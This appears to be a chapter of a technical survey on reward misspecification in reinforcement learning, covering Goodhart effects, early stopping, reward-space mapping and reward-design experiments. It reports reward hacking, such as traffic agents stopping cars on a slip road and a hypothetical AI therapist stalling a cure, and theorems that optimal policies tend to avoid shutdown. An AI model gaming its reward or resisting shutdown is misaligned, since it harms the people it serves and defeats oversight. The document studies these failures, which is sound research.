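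Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can often return to valuable states with a low reward but not to states with a high one. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist might earn more reward by repeating the easy exercises forever than by curing the patient. The theorem covers only the three-state example. They also acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict, because real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

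### The geometry of too much training

Marklund and colleagues also illustrate their example by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in the three states. No policy can spend even one per cent of its time at the terminal goal, so the possible points form a very flat triangle. With $\beta = 0.03$, the intended and training rewards differ in direction by only about 1.5 degrees, but the triangle is so flat that this changes which corner lies furthest in the reward's direction.

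The picture describes the end of training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of geometry to explain what happens during training. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on an imperfect reward first improves behaviour by the intended standard, then worsens it.

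The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex shape with flat sides. Suppose training starts from a policy inside the shape and always moves in the direction that raises the training return fastest. If the training and intended rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, the intended return rises too. Eventually the path hits a side of the shape and can't leave, so it follows the side in a direction that still raises the training return but may lower the intended return.

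The robot with $w = 2$ and $c = 0.5$ shows how this works. Suppose it commits to one plan at the start, and before training it picks each plan with equal probability. Following the steepest path through its occupancy measures gives these results:

| Stage of training | Shortcut | Detour | Stay | Training return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.87 | 2.87 |
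| Path reaches a side | 61% | 39% | 0% | 5.86 | 4.03 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.05 | 3.05 |

At first the robot learns to stay put less often, which raises the return under both reward functions. Once it never stays put, the only way to raise the training return is to replace detours with shortcuts, which lowers the intended return. The training return rises throughout, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop training.

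When the path turns at a side, the intended return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the training reward and the perpendicular to that side. For the robot, these angles are about 76 and 22 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the training return rises less and less steeply along the path. Later sides are therefore closer to perpendicular to the training reward, so a smaller angle between the two rewards can be enough to make the intended return fall.

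To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, grids with a cliff, tree-shaped decision problems and random ones with up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the intended reward and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten training rewards. They then optimised each training reward with varying degrees of pressure. As the pressure increased, the intended return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 runs, which shows that the effect can occur without a contrived example. This figure isn't an estimate of how often a carefully designed reward would fail, because it includes drops of any size and depends on the mix of environments and rewards they chose.

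The geometry also suggests when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the training reward $R$ and the intended reward is at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that she should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1}) - J_R(\pi_i)}{\lVert d^{\pi_{i+1}} - d^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR\rVert.$$

The left side is the rate at which training return increases per unit of change in the occupancy measure. On the right, $MR$ is the part of the reward that affects comparisons between policies, and its length is the highest possible rate. When the rate falls below the threshold, the next policy would be worse than the current one under some reward function within the angle $\theta$. If the rate falls steadily along the path, as it does on the steepest path, stopping at that point gives the best worst-case return on the path.

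For the robot, the gain is 0.47 per unit until the path reaches the side and 0.18 afterwards. With $\theta$ at 76 degrees, the threshold is 0.45, so training stops at the side and the intended return is 4.03 instead of 3.05. If the training reward had been correct, stopping there would have lowered the return by 0.19.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of intended return, compared with training to the end, ranged from 10 per cent in the random problems to 44 per cent in the cliff grids. Losses varied widely. In the random problems, the median loss was only about 0.1 per cent, and in some runs stopping early increased the intended return substantially. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly when avoiding a drop is essential. It also requires a trustworthy upper limit for $\theta$, and if the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as that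 of ordinary training.

### Smoothing the map with an entropy bonus

Instead of stopping early, a designer can pay the agent to keep its options open. The entropy of a policy in a state,

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. Adding $\alpha H$ to the reward at every step makes the optimal policy unique and random. It takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ includes future bonuses. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how random it is, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the policy concentrates on the best actions.

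This removes the jumps. Xu proves that if two reward functions differ by at most $d$ everywhere, the total variation distance between their entropy-regularised policies in any state is at most

$$\frac{d}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

The proof first shows that the values with the bonus still change by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, for the same reason as before. It then uses the formula for the probabilities to show that a change of $x$ in the values changes the probabilities by at most $x/(2\alpha)$ in total variation distance.

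Suppose the robot commits to a plan at the start and has a temperature of 0.1. At $w = 2.47$ the detour is worth 0.0095 less than the shortcut, and the robot takes the detour with probability 0.476. At $w = 2.49$ the detour is worth 0.0105 more, and the probability is 0.526. The probability therefore rises by 0.05 instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Xu's bound on this change is $0.02/(2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) = 1$, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The temperature would have to be at least 2 for the bound to guarantee a change of at most 0.05.

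Such a high temperature reduces the original reward the policy earns. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that researchers have used the bonus to prove that training converges exponentially fast, but that the resulting policy may not be optimal for the original reward. Once we count its bonus, the regularised policy earns at least as much as the ordinary optimal policy, so it loses at most the bonus, which never exceeds $\alpha\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. Since the robot makes only one choice among three plans, it loses at most $\alpha\log 3$, or about $1.1\alpha$.

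The table shows what the robot does at different temperatures when its training reward is exactly right, with $w = 5$ and $c = 0.5$.

| Temperature | Chance of breaking the vase | Regret under intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.79 |

Lower temperatures lose little return here because the detour has a much higher return than the other plans. Near the boundary, smoothing has a larger effect and can raise or lower the expected return under the intended reward. At $w = 2.47$ and a temperature of 0.1, the robot sometimes spares the vase, and this return is 4.25, compared with 3.05 without smoothing. At $w = 2.49$ and the same temperature, it sometimes breaks the vase, and the return is 4.38 instead of 5.57.

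Smoothing does little to correct the robot's behaviour when the reward is wrong by a wider margin. At $w = 2$, the shortcut leads by 0.48, nearly five times the temperature, and the robot still breaks the vase more than 99 per cent of the time.

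## Mapping a large problem by sampling rewards and training policies

The exact methods need a known transition function and a list of non-dominated policies short enough to compute. Neither is available for a walking robot with dozens of joints. Researchers can still sample reward functions at random, train a policy on each one and observe how the policies behave. The resulting map is a set of sampled reward functions, each labelled with the behaviour of the policy trained on it, instead of regions with exact boundaries.

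### The procedure

1. Choose a family of reward functions and a distribution over it. Scaling doesn't change which policy is optimal, so fix one number, such as the robot's 10 for a delivery, and let the others vary.
2. Draw reward functions and train policies on each, using several random seeds.
3. Describe what each policy does. The occupancy measure is the fullest description, but it has one entry per state and action. Component returns (discounted deliveries, breakages and moves for the robot) or statistics of recorded trajectories are more practical.
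4. Score the policies under each other's training rewards. If a policy trained on reward function $A$ beats the one trained on $B$ under $B$ itself, the run on $B$ fell short of the optimum, and its label is unreliable.
5. Cluster the policies whose descriptions are close, and label each reward function with the cluster of its policy.
6. Score every policy under the intended reward to get its regret.
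7. Where neighbouring reward functions have different labels, sample again between them.

Suppose the mapper fixes $c$ at 0.5 and tries every whole-number vase penalty from 0 to 8. The robot takes the shortcut at 0, 1 and 2 and the detour from 3 upwards, so the boundary lies between 2 and 3. Bisecting that interval seven times narrows it to a width of less than 0.01.

| Halving | Penalty tried | Plan | Boundary lies between |
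|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Detour | 2 and 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | Shortcut | 2.25 and 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.375 | Shortcut | 2.375 and 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.4375 | Shortcut | 2.4375 and 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.4688 | Shortcut | 2.4688 and 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.4844 | Detour | 2.4688 and 2.4844 |
| 7 | 2.4766 | Shortcut | 2.4766 and 2.4844 |

The search takes 16 solutions, while an even grid with the same resolution would need 1,025. But at the last halving the two plans' training returns differ by only 0.003, so the method needs an exact solver to narrow the interval this far. If returns vary by 0.1 from seed to seed, there is little point in narrowing it much below 0.1.

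Optimality regions are convex, so the mapper doesn't need to sample between two neighbouring reward functions that share an optimal policy, or inside a triangle or larger cell whose corners all share one. Being in the same cluster isn't enough, because a cluster may combine several regions into a shape that isn't convex.

Random draws estimate well how much of the family a behaviour covers. With 100 draws from the robot's box, the estimated share for the detour, whose true value is 41 per cent, has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That error would be no larger with a thousand weights instead of two. Small regions are harder to find, because the mapper needs about $3/p$ draws for a 95 per cent chance of hitting a region with share $p$ at least once.

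### Ten million random rewards

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, sampled on a much larger scale. They used a small textbook grid in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They fixed a target policy, then drew a random reward between −1 and 1 for every state and checked whether the optimal policy matched the target. It did for 5,000 of about 10 million reward functions, or 0.05 per cent.

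The test was strict because the policies had to agree in every state. Accepting any policy with low regret would have kept at least as many reward functions, and perhaps far more.

For each of the 5,000 reward functions, Sowerby and colleagues then trained a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They counted how often, over 10,000 steps, the agent's highest-ranked action matched the target policy's. The counts differed widely, although fully optimising any of the 5,000 reward functions leads to the same policy.

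A quantity called the subjective discount predicted fast learning fairly well. For a given reward function, it is the lowest value to which one can reduce the environment's discount factor while the optimal policy continues to match the target at every value along the way. A reward function with a low subjective discount still leads to the target when the agent looks only a few steps ahead.

A chain of 60 states shows how large the differences can be. The agent starts at one end and has to walk to the other. A reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 1 for each step have the same optimal policy, but the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best is 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. An agent that starts with all its estimates at zero learns nothing from the goal reward until it reaches the goal by chance, while the step penalty pushes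 it away from actions it has already tried. As Sowerby and colleagues recount, Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that the number of steps needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but is only on the order of $|A||S|^2$ under the step penalty.

Two reward functions can both be in the near-optimal reward set and still produce different policies after the same amount of training. A sampled map therefore depends on the training budget, so a mapper should report the budget with the map.

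### What a share of rewards means

The 0.05 per cent would be the chance that a designer gets the grid right only if designers' errors followed the sampling distribution, and the same is true of the shares of the robot's box. Designers don't draw a separate random number for each state. The textbook's reward function, for example, gives −0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and −1 for lava. A Q-learning agent trained on it preferred the target action on 83,666 of its first 100,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs.

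Some behaviours do have a large share under a wide range of distributions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves this for behaviours that keep options open, using rewards that depend only on the state. Its definition of "most reward functions" does not require choosing a distribution. Instead, it uses all the versions of a reward function that can be made by shuffling its numbers among the states. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of these versions favour that action over the alternative as favour the alternative over it.

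Suppose a robot on a track has to park permanently, and only the reward of its final parking bay matters. The left branch leads to one bay and the right branch to two. If the three bays have different rewards, there are six ways to rank them by reward, and the best bay is on the right in four of those rankings.

The general proof swaps rewards between matching states. If the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left, this swap turns every reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so at least as many favour the right as the left. If the right also has an option that has no counterpart on the left and is the single best option for some reward function, then the reverse claim, that at least as many favour the left, is false.

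When an agent maximises its long-run average reward, its optimal behaviour depends on the states and cycles where it can end up. Shutdown is usually a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, so it counts as only one of these options. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown, provided the agent has at least two other states where it could stay. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it better not to walk into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

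The discount factor also affects how likely each branch is to be best. When it is 0, only the next state's reward matters. If the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the left and right branches are then equally likely to be best, however many bays lie beyond them.

Turner and colleagues also apply the idea to a room with a vase, where they expect optimal policies to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. However, the shortcut covers 45 per cent of the delivery robot's box and the detour covers 41 per cent. These results are compatible because they count different reward functions. The shuffles include rewards for wandering or for standing beside an intact vase, while every reward function in the box gives the same reward for a delivery and never rewards a move.

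The most serious objection to drawing practical conclusions from the theorems is that the results depend on which reward functions are counted, and designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to write good reward functions and are more likely to write some of the shuffled versions than others. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it, because they count reward functions without measuring how close the bad ones are to those a careful designer would write.

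Critics such as LeCun and Zador had objected that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. The theorems answer this objection because they assume only an optimal policy and an environment with the right symmetry.

Another objection is that trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, because researchers keep bringing policies closer to the optimum, but they prove them only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Irregular randomness can also break the exact symmetry that the proofs rely on. The results for average reward concern where an agent ends up, so the agent could still pass through a state where it wouldn't stay.

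### Training on fewer rewards

The halving search doesn't use the policies' component returns. A mapper who knows these returns for two policies can calculate the boundary between them directly. The mapper then only has to check whether a third policy does better at that boundary, and can do so with one more training run there.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards at once, has turned this into a method called optimistic linear support. Its goal is a convex coverage set, a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighting of the objectives. Suppose the vase penalty is 4 and $c$ runs from 0 to 3:

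1. Solve the problem at both ends. The detour is best at $c = 0$, with a return of 7.29, and staying put is best at $c = 3$, with a return of 0.
2. Find where the known policies tie. The detour's return reaches 0 at $c = 2.12$.
3. Work out how much a missing policy could add there. The best achievable return is convex in $c$, so at $c = 2.12$ it lies on or below the straight line joining the two solved points, which is at 2.14.
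4. Solve the problem at the tie. The shortcut is best, with a return of 0.97, so it joins the list.
5. Repeat at the new ties, starting with the one that has the most room for improvement. The detour and the shortcut tie at $c = 1.49$, and the shortcut and staying put tie at 2.63. Neither solution turns up anything better, so the list is complete.

Five solutions give the exact map along the line. A mapper who can't finish can stop when the possible improvement is small everywhere, but as with any incomplete list of policies, this does not limit regret under the intended reward. With trained policies, the bound in step 3 is also only approximate. A training run that stops short of the optimum makes the bound too low, so the search may end too soon.

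### Sharing experience between rewards

The transitions in an environment don't depend on the reward function, so experience from training on one can help with all the others. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this can save. They consider an agent that knows $M$ reward functions in advance but doesn't know the transition function, and has to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for each. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs about

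$$\frac{SAH^3\log M}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, apart from further logarithmic factors. Separate training multiplies the cost of a single reward function by $M$. Going from 10 reward functions to 1,000 therefore costs 100 times as much with separate training, but only about three times as much with the shared method.

The algorithm keeps one estimate of the transition function for all the reward functions. For each one, it computes an optimistic estimate of the best return, then runs new episodes to get a cautious estimate of the return of its current policies. A large gap between the two means the agent still has much to learn about that reward function, so the algorithm pursues it more often in the next phase.

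No method can use far fewer episodes while $\log M$ is below the number of states. Beyond that point, exploring without any reward function in mind takes no more episodes, about $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$, and covers every possible reward function. The algorithm saves episodes but not computation, because it still computes a value function for each of the $M$ reward functions before every learning episode. It therefore helps most when each trial takes a lot of time or money, as with a physical robot.

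*Multi-Reward Best Policy Identification* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) requires the exactly optimal policy for every reward function, with a chosen level of confidence. The bound on the number of samples its method needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best action and the next-best one, so the reward functions nearest a boundary account for most of the samples. The robot's shortcut leads by 0.48 at $w = 2$ and by 0.003 at the last halving. If the robot's moves had random outcomes, this scaling would make the last comparison require roughly 27,000 times as many samples as the first. The method has no guarantee at an exact tie, because it assumes that each reward function has a single optimal policy.

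Russo and Vannella also built a version for neural networks and tested it on a cart that has to balance a pole at a given position. The agent's exploration was aimed at five target positions. In the easier setting, an average of 21.3 per cent of its steps earned reward for a given position, against 1.3 per cent for the best of three general exploration methods. For five new random positions, the figures were 23.1 and 1.4 per cent. They suggest that the new positions were easier because few lay at the extremes. In a second task, with random unseen rewards, their method did about as well as the competing methods. These figures measure how much useful experience the agent gathered, not how good a policy trained on it would be.

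Forward-backward representations aim to supply a policy for any later reward function with no further training. Before anyone chooses a reward function, the agent trains a family of policies $\pi_z$, indexed by a vector $z$, and two networks $F$ and $B$. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$, the discounted frequency of its visits to $(s',a')$ should be approximately

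$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency of $(s',a')$ in the training data. Return is reward times occupancy, so the value of action $a$ under a reward function $R$ is approximately $F(s,a,z)^\top z_R$, with

$$z_R = \sum_{s',a'} \rho(s',a')\,R(s',a')\,B(s',a').$$

The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. When $z = z_R$, this is the best action according to the policy's own values, so the policy would be optimal if the approximation were exact.

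Someone mapping the problem could then label thousands of reward functions with the compute of one long training run. But in a large problem, $z$ has far fewer entries than the reward table, so different reward functions can share the same $z_R$. Those reward functions get the same policy, even if an exact solver would give them different ones. The method is therefore better suited to a first survey than to locating the boundaries between behaviours, where ordinary training is the safer check.

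### Different policies under one reward

Some methods keep the reward function fixed and search for policies that behave differently but achieve near-optimal return. They explore the set of near-optimal policies, $\Pi_\varepsilon(R^*)$, rather than the near-optimal reward set.

DOMiNO, which Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, introduced, trains several policies at once. Each must earn at least a share $\alpha$ of the best return, and subject to that, the policies should behave as differently as possible. To measure the difference, DOMiNO averages a list of features, such as joint positions and speeds, over the states each policy visits. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features, $\psi^i$ its average for policy $i$ and $\psi^j$ the average for the most similar other policy, then policy $i$ earns a diversity reward of

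$$\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i - \psi^j).$$

The algorithm adds this to the original reward and adjusts the weights during training. If a policy's return falls below the required share, the original reward gets more weight.

When a simulated walker was rewarded for standing, DOMiNO found policies that stood on both legs, stood on one leg, spread the legs or stamped. Training only one policy would not show a designer that the reward function permits all of these behaviours.

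For the delivery robot with $\alpha = 0.9$, optimising the same objective would produce a policy that takes the shortcut 22 per cent of the time and the detour otherwise. Of all the mixtures of the three plans that earn 90 per cent of the best return, this one differs most from always taking the detour. Sampling reward functions would almost never reveal it, because it is optimal only when the shortcut and the detour have the same return.

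The search doesn't automatically produce a fixed reward function that would lead to each policy. Each DOMiNO policy has its own mixture of rewards, but the diversity part of that mixture changes as the other policies change.

Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, look for different routes instead. Their method, Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives, divides the space into cells and joins them into corridors. For each corridor it trains a policy on a modified problem, in which leaving by the side ends the episode with no further reward and reaching the far end gives the best return available from there. In the real environment, an agent that follows this policy and switches to the optimal one when it leaves the corridor gets at least as high a return as the policy gets in the modified problem, so the method can guarantee that each option it offers is near-optimal.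 It also abandons a corridor and all its extensions as soon as no exit from the corridor is good enough.

On a frozen lake with holes, where moves sometimes slip sideways, the method found one corridor of five cells that preserved 99 per cent of the best return, and a second when the requirement fell to 90 per cent. The agent reached the end of the first corridor in 48.6 per cent of trials and the end of the second in 72.6 per cent. The second corridor stops well short of the goal, so its higher rate doesn't show that it is safer. Two evolutionary algorithms almost never followed the first corridor, and the better of them followed the second in 38.2 per cent of trials. Brindise and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. The choice of cells largely determines which routes count as different.

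Policies can also behave identically and still differ in other ways. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy the same expert taxi driver, changing only the random seed. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then did an exact check of everything each policy could do and grouped together the policies that behaved identically, which gave ten classes. The largest class contained 82 policies, all of which always finished the five jobs.

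Gross and colleagues then lengthened the task for five policies from this class that gave different weight to features such as fuel and position. With seven jobs, the policies' chances of finishing were 0, 0, 17.6, 94 and 100 per cent. With nine, all five failed every time. The experiment involved no reward function, but it shows that policies clustered together because they behave alike in the environment where the mapper observed them may behave quite differently elsewhere.

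### How a sampled map goes wrong

A coarse grid can miss a whole region. In the example with a vase penalty of 4, solving the problem only at the two ends and placing the boundary at $c = 2.12$ would miss the shortcut, which is optimal on 38 per cent of the line.

Noise between seeds can look like a boundary. In the taxi experiment, 18 of 100 runs ended outside the main class although all had the same training data. If each run had an 18 per cent chance of going wrong, single runs on two neighbouring reward functions would give different results about 30 per cent of the time, even with no boundary between them. With five runs each and a majority vote, they would differ about 8 per cent of the time. Majority voting fails when training goes wrong in the same way most of the time, but scoring each policy under its neighbour's reward function can still expose the mistake. If a run at $w = 3$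 produces the shortcut, a neighbour's detour will score higher under the $w = 3$ reward function.

A poorly chosen clustering threshold can hide differences in behaviour that matter. Measured by deliveries, breakages and moves, the shortcut and the detour are 1.84 apart, and each is further than that from staying put. A threshold of 2 therefore merges the shortcut with the detour, and the map no longer distinguishes breaking the vase from avoiding it. A threshold of 0.3 is too small, because it puts a robot that waits one step before taking the detour in a separate group. A threshold of 1 gives the right three groups, but the mapper can know this only by looking at what the policies in each group do.

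Taking more samples can't reveal behaviour that a narrow family of reward functions excludes. Sampling can also miss part of a wide family if the distribution almost never reaches it. Sowerby and colleagues sampled 10 million random reward functions, and the lowest subjective discount they found was about 0.55. A linear program that searched directly for a reward function with the same target policy found one with a subjective discount of almost zero.

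## How sensitive trained agents in simulators have proved to be

The boundaries on an exact map show where the optimal policy changes. A learning algorithm works from limited experience and may never find the optimum, so a trained agent's behaviour can change at other points on the map. It can also change when the reward function stays the same.

### A pit with a known threshold

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, presents a teaching tool small enough for anyone to compute the boundary exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a 5×5 grid and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight moves away. Each move costs 0.1, except that the move into the goal earns 10. The move into either of two pits, each four moves from the start, normally costs 10. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode. With a discount of 0.95, the route to the goal returns

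$$-0.1\,(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^6) + 0.95^7\times 10 = 6.38.$$

If a student changes the reward for entering a pit to $p$, the route into a pit returns $0.857p - 0.285$, which exceeds 6.38 when $p$ is above 7.774. Jueng trained Q-learning agents for 600 episodes each, with ten random seeds on each side of this threshold.

| Reward for a pit | Return from going to the goal | Return from going to a pit | Optimal route | Learned route |
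|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6.38 | −8.86 | Goal | Goal |
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit, with all 10 seeds |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit, with all 10 seeds |

At 20, the map predicts the behaviour correctly. The student has written a bad reward function, and the agents have optimised it. At 5, the map mispredicts every agent's behaviour. The reward function the agents trained on still makes the goal worth 2.38 more than a pit, but every training episode ended in a pit. The pits are closer, and falling into one ends the episode, so the agents hardly ever got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. With unlimited training, an agent that kept exploring would eventually learn to prefer the goal.

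The two failures look identical to anyone watching the agent, and Jueng admits to first mistaking the one at 5 for an agent exploiting a bad reward. Someone who mapped this grid by training agents would put the boundary between −10 and 5 instead of at 7.774. Running more seeds wouldn't have revealed the error, since all ten gave the same result.

### Three causes and a test

A trained agent may behave differently after a designer changes its reward function for three reasons. The change may have altered which behaviour is optimal. It may have left the optimal behaviour unchanged but caused the learning algorithm to learn a different policy. Or the two training runs may differ only because they used different random seeds.

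The agent's regret under the intended reward $R^*$ splits in a way that helps to separate them. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal for $R^*$, $\pi_R$ optimal for the training reward $R$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy the agent actually learned. Then

$$\text{Reg}_{R^*}(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J_{R^*}(\pi^*) - J_{R^*}(\pi_R)}_{\text{due to the reward}} + \underbrace{J_{R^*}(\pi_R) - J_{R^*}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{due to the learner}}.$$

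If the grid's original rewards are the intended ones, an agent that enters a pit has a regret of 15.24. All of this regret comes from the first term when the pit reward is 20, and from the second when it is 5. An exact map shows only the first term, which can't be negative. The second term can be negative because an agent that fails to optimise a bad reward function may do better by the designer's standard than one that succeeds.

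In a small problem, the designer can compute $\pi_R$ and compare it with the learned policy, as Jueng did. In a large one, she can use the policies she has already trained. Suppose the agent learned $\pi_1$ under the old reward function and $\pi_2$ under the new one:

1. Train with several seeds on each reward function. If the policies vary as much within a reward function as between the two, the seed is enough to explain the difference.
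2. Score $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ under the new reward function, as when checking the labels of a sampled map. If $\pi_1$ scores higher, the learning path is at fault.
3. If $\pi_2$ scores higher and $\pi_1$ was optimal before, the optimum has moved. The agent may still have stopped short of the new one.
4. If $\pi_1$ scored higher in step 2, restart training on the new reward function from $\pi_1$. If the agent keeps to $\pi_1$, its difficulty was in finding that policy.

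At a pit reward of 5, step 2 gives 6.38 for the old route and 4.00 for the new one, so the learning path caused the change. At a pit reward of 20, it gives 6.38 for the old route and 16.86 for the new one, so the optimum has moved. The designer can run this test without knowing the threshold, but it can only compare policies that somebody has found. If no run had reached the goal, the designer would have had nothing to compare the pit with.

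### The same reward with a more capable agent

The best-known experiments on flawed training rewards varied the agent and kept each reward function fixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulators. Some gave the designer's concerns the wrong weights, some used a different measure of a concern, and some measured a concern in only part of the simulated world. For each reward function, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored them by the intended reward.

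| Simulator | Flawed reward functions | Intended return fell as agents grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic problem, the agent controls some of the cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short journeys, but the training reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The cars on the motorway far outnumber those waiting to join, so the average speed rose, but journeys became much longer for passengers in the stopped cars.

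These sudden shifts differ from the jumps that Xu proved can happen at a tie, which follow a small change in the reward function. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the reward function and its optimal policy stayed the same while the agents became better at finding high-scoring policies. The delivery robot could show the same effect. With a vase penalty of $w = 2$, the shortcut is optimal, but a robot that can't learn to steer through the gap would take the detour and leave the vase intact. The reward term of its regret would be 2.52 and the learner term −2.52. A more skilful robot with the same reward function would take the shortcut and break the vase.

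In the insulin simulator, the decline was gradual. The training reward measured the patient's health risk, while the intended reward was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin, but at \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose standard is used, since a patient who could afford the insulin would prefer the larger network's treatment.

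Agents can also be made more capable by giving them finer control or longer training, rather than larger networks. In the traffic problem, finer control of acceleration lowered the intended return while the training return stayed about the same. In Riverraid, neither flawed reward function did harm as the networks grew, but longer training on a reward function that gave too little weight to smooth flying first raised the intended return and then lowered it. A reward function can therefore be harmless when agents become more capable in one way and still do harm when they become more capable in another.

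The training and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of the problems, including some where the intended return fell. The correlation was somewhat lower for trained agents than for the same agents early in training. A designer who checked it early would have overestimated how trustworthy the reward function would be for trained agents.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without scoring them by the intended reward. They compared each policy's actions with those of a small network that people had already judged acceptable. Each of their three main detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five problems, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

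### Reward functions that experts write by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Designers who work this way adjust the reward function until one particular learning algorithm does well on it, and the result may work badly with any other algorithm.

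Booth and colleagues used a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each step it isn't hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. Each reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the points the agents scored during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

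| Change | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C (two deep learning algorithms) | 107 | 0.25 |
| The five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The first three rows may partly reflect changes in the optimal policy, because a new discount factor can change which policy is optimal. The fourth row reflects only the learner, because a new learning rate leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The 107 reward functions in the last two rows all have the right optimal policy when food and water are close together, so an exact map of that layout would give them all a regret of zero. But with one of these reward functions, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 points over their training,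 while agents trained with A2C averaged 107 points.

Most of the correlations probably make the rankings look less predictable than they are. Each score is an average over only ten runs, and random variation between runs lowers a rank correlation even when the true order is the same. Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme comparisons, some of them 1,000 times, and the large differences remained. The scores also count points from all of training, so a reward function that produces the right behaviour slowly ranks below one that produces it quickly.

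They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this task. The researchers computed the optimal policy for each reward function, to judge it separately from the algorithm. In the easiest layout, 83 per cent of the reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47 per cent did when food and water were in opposite corners.

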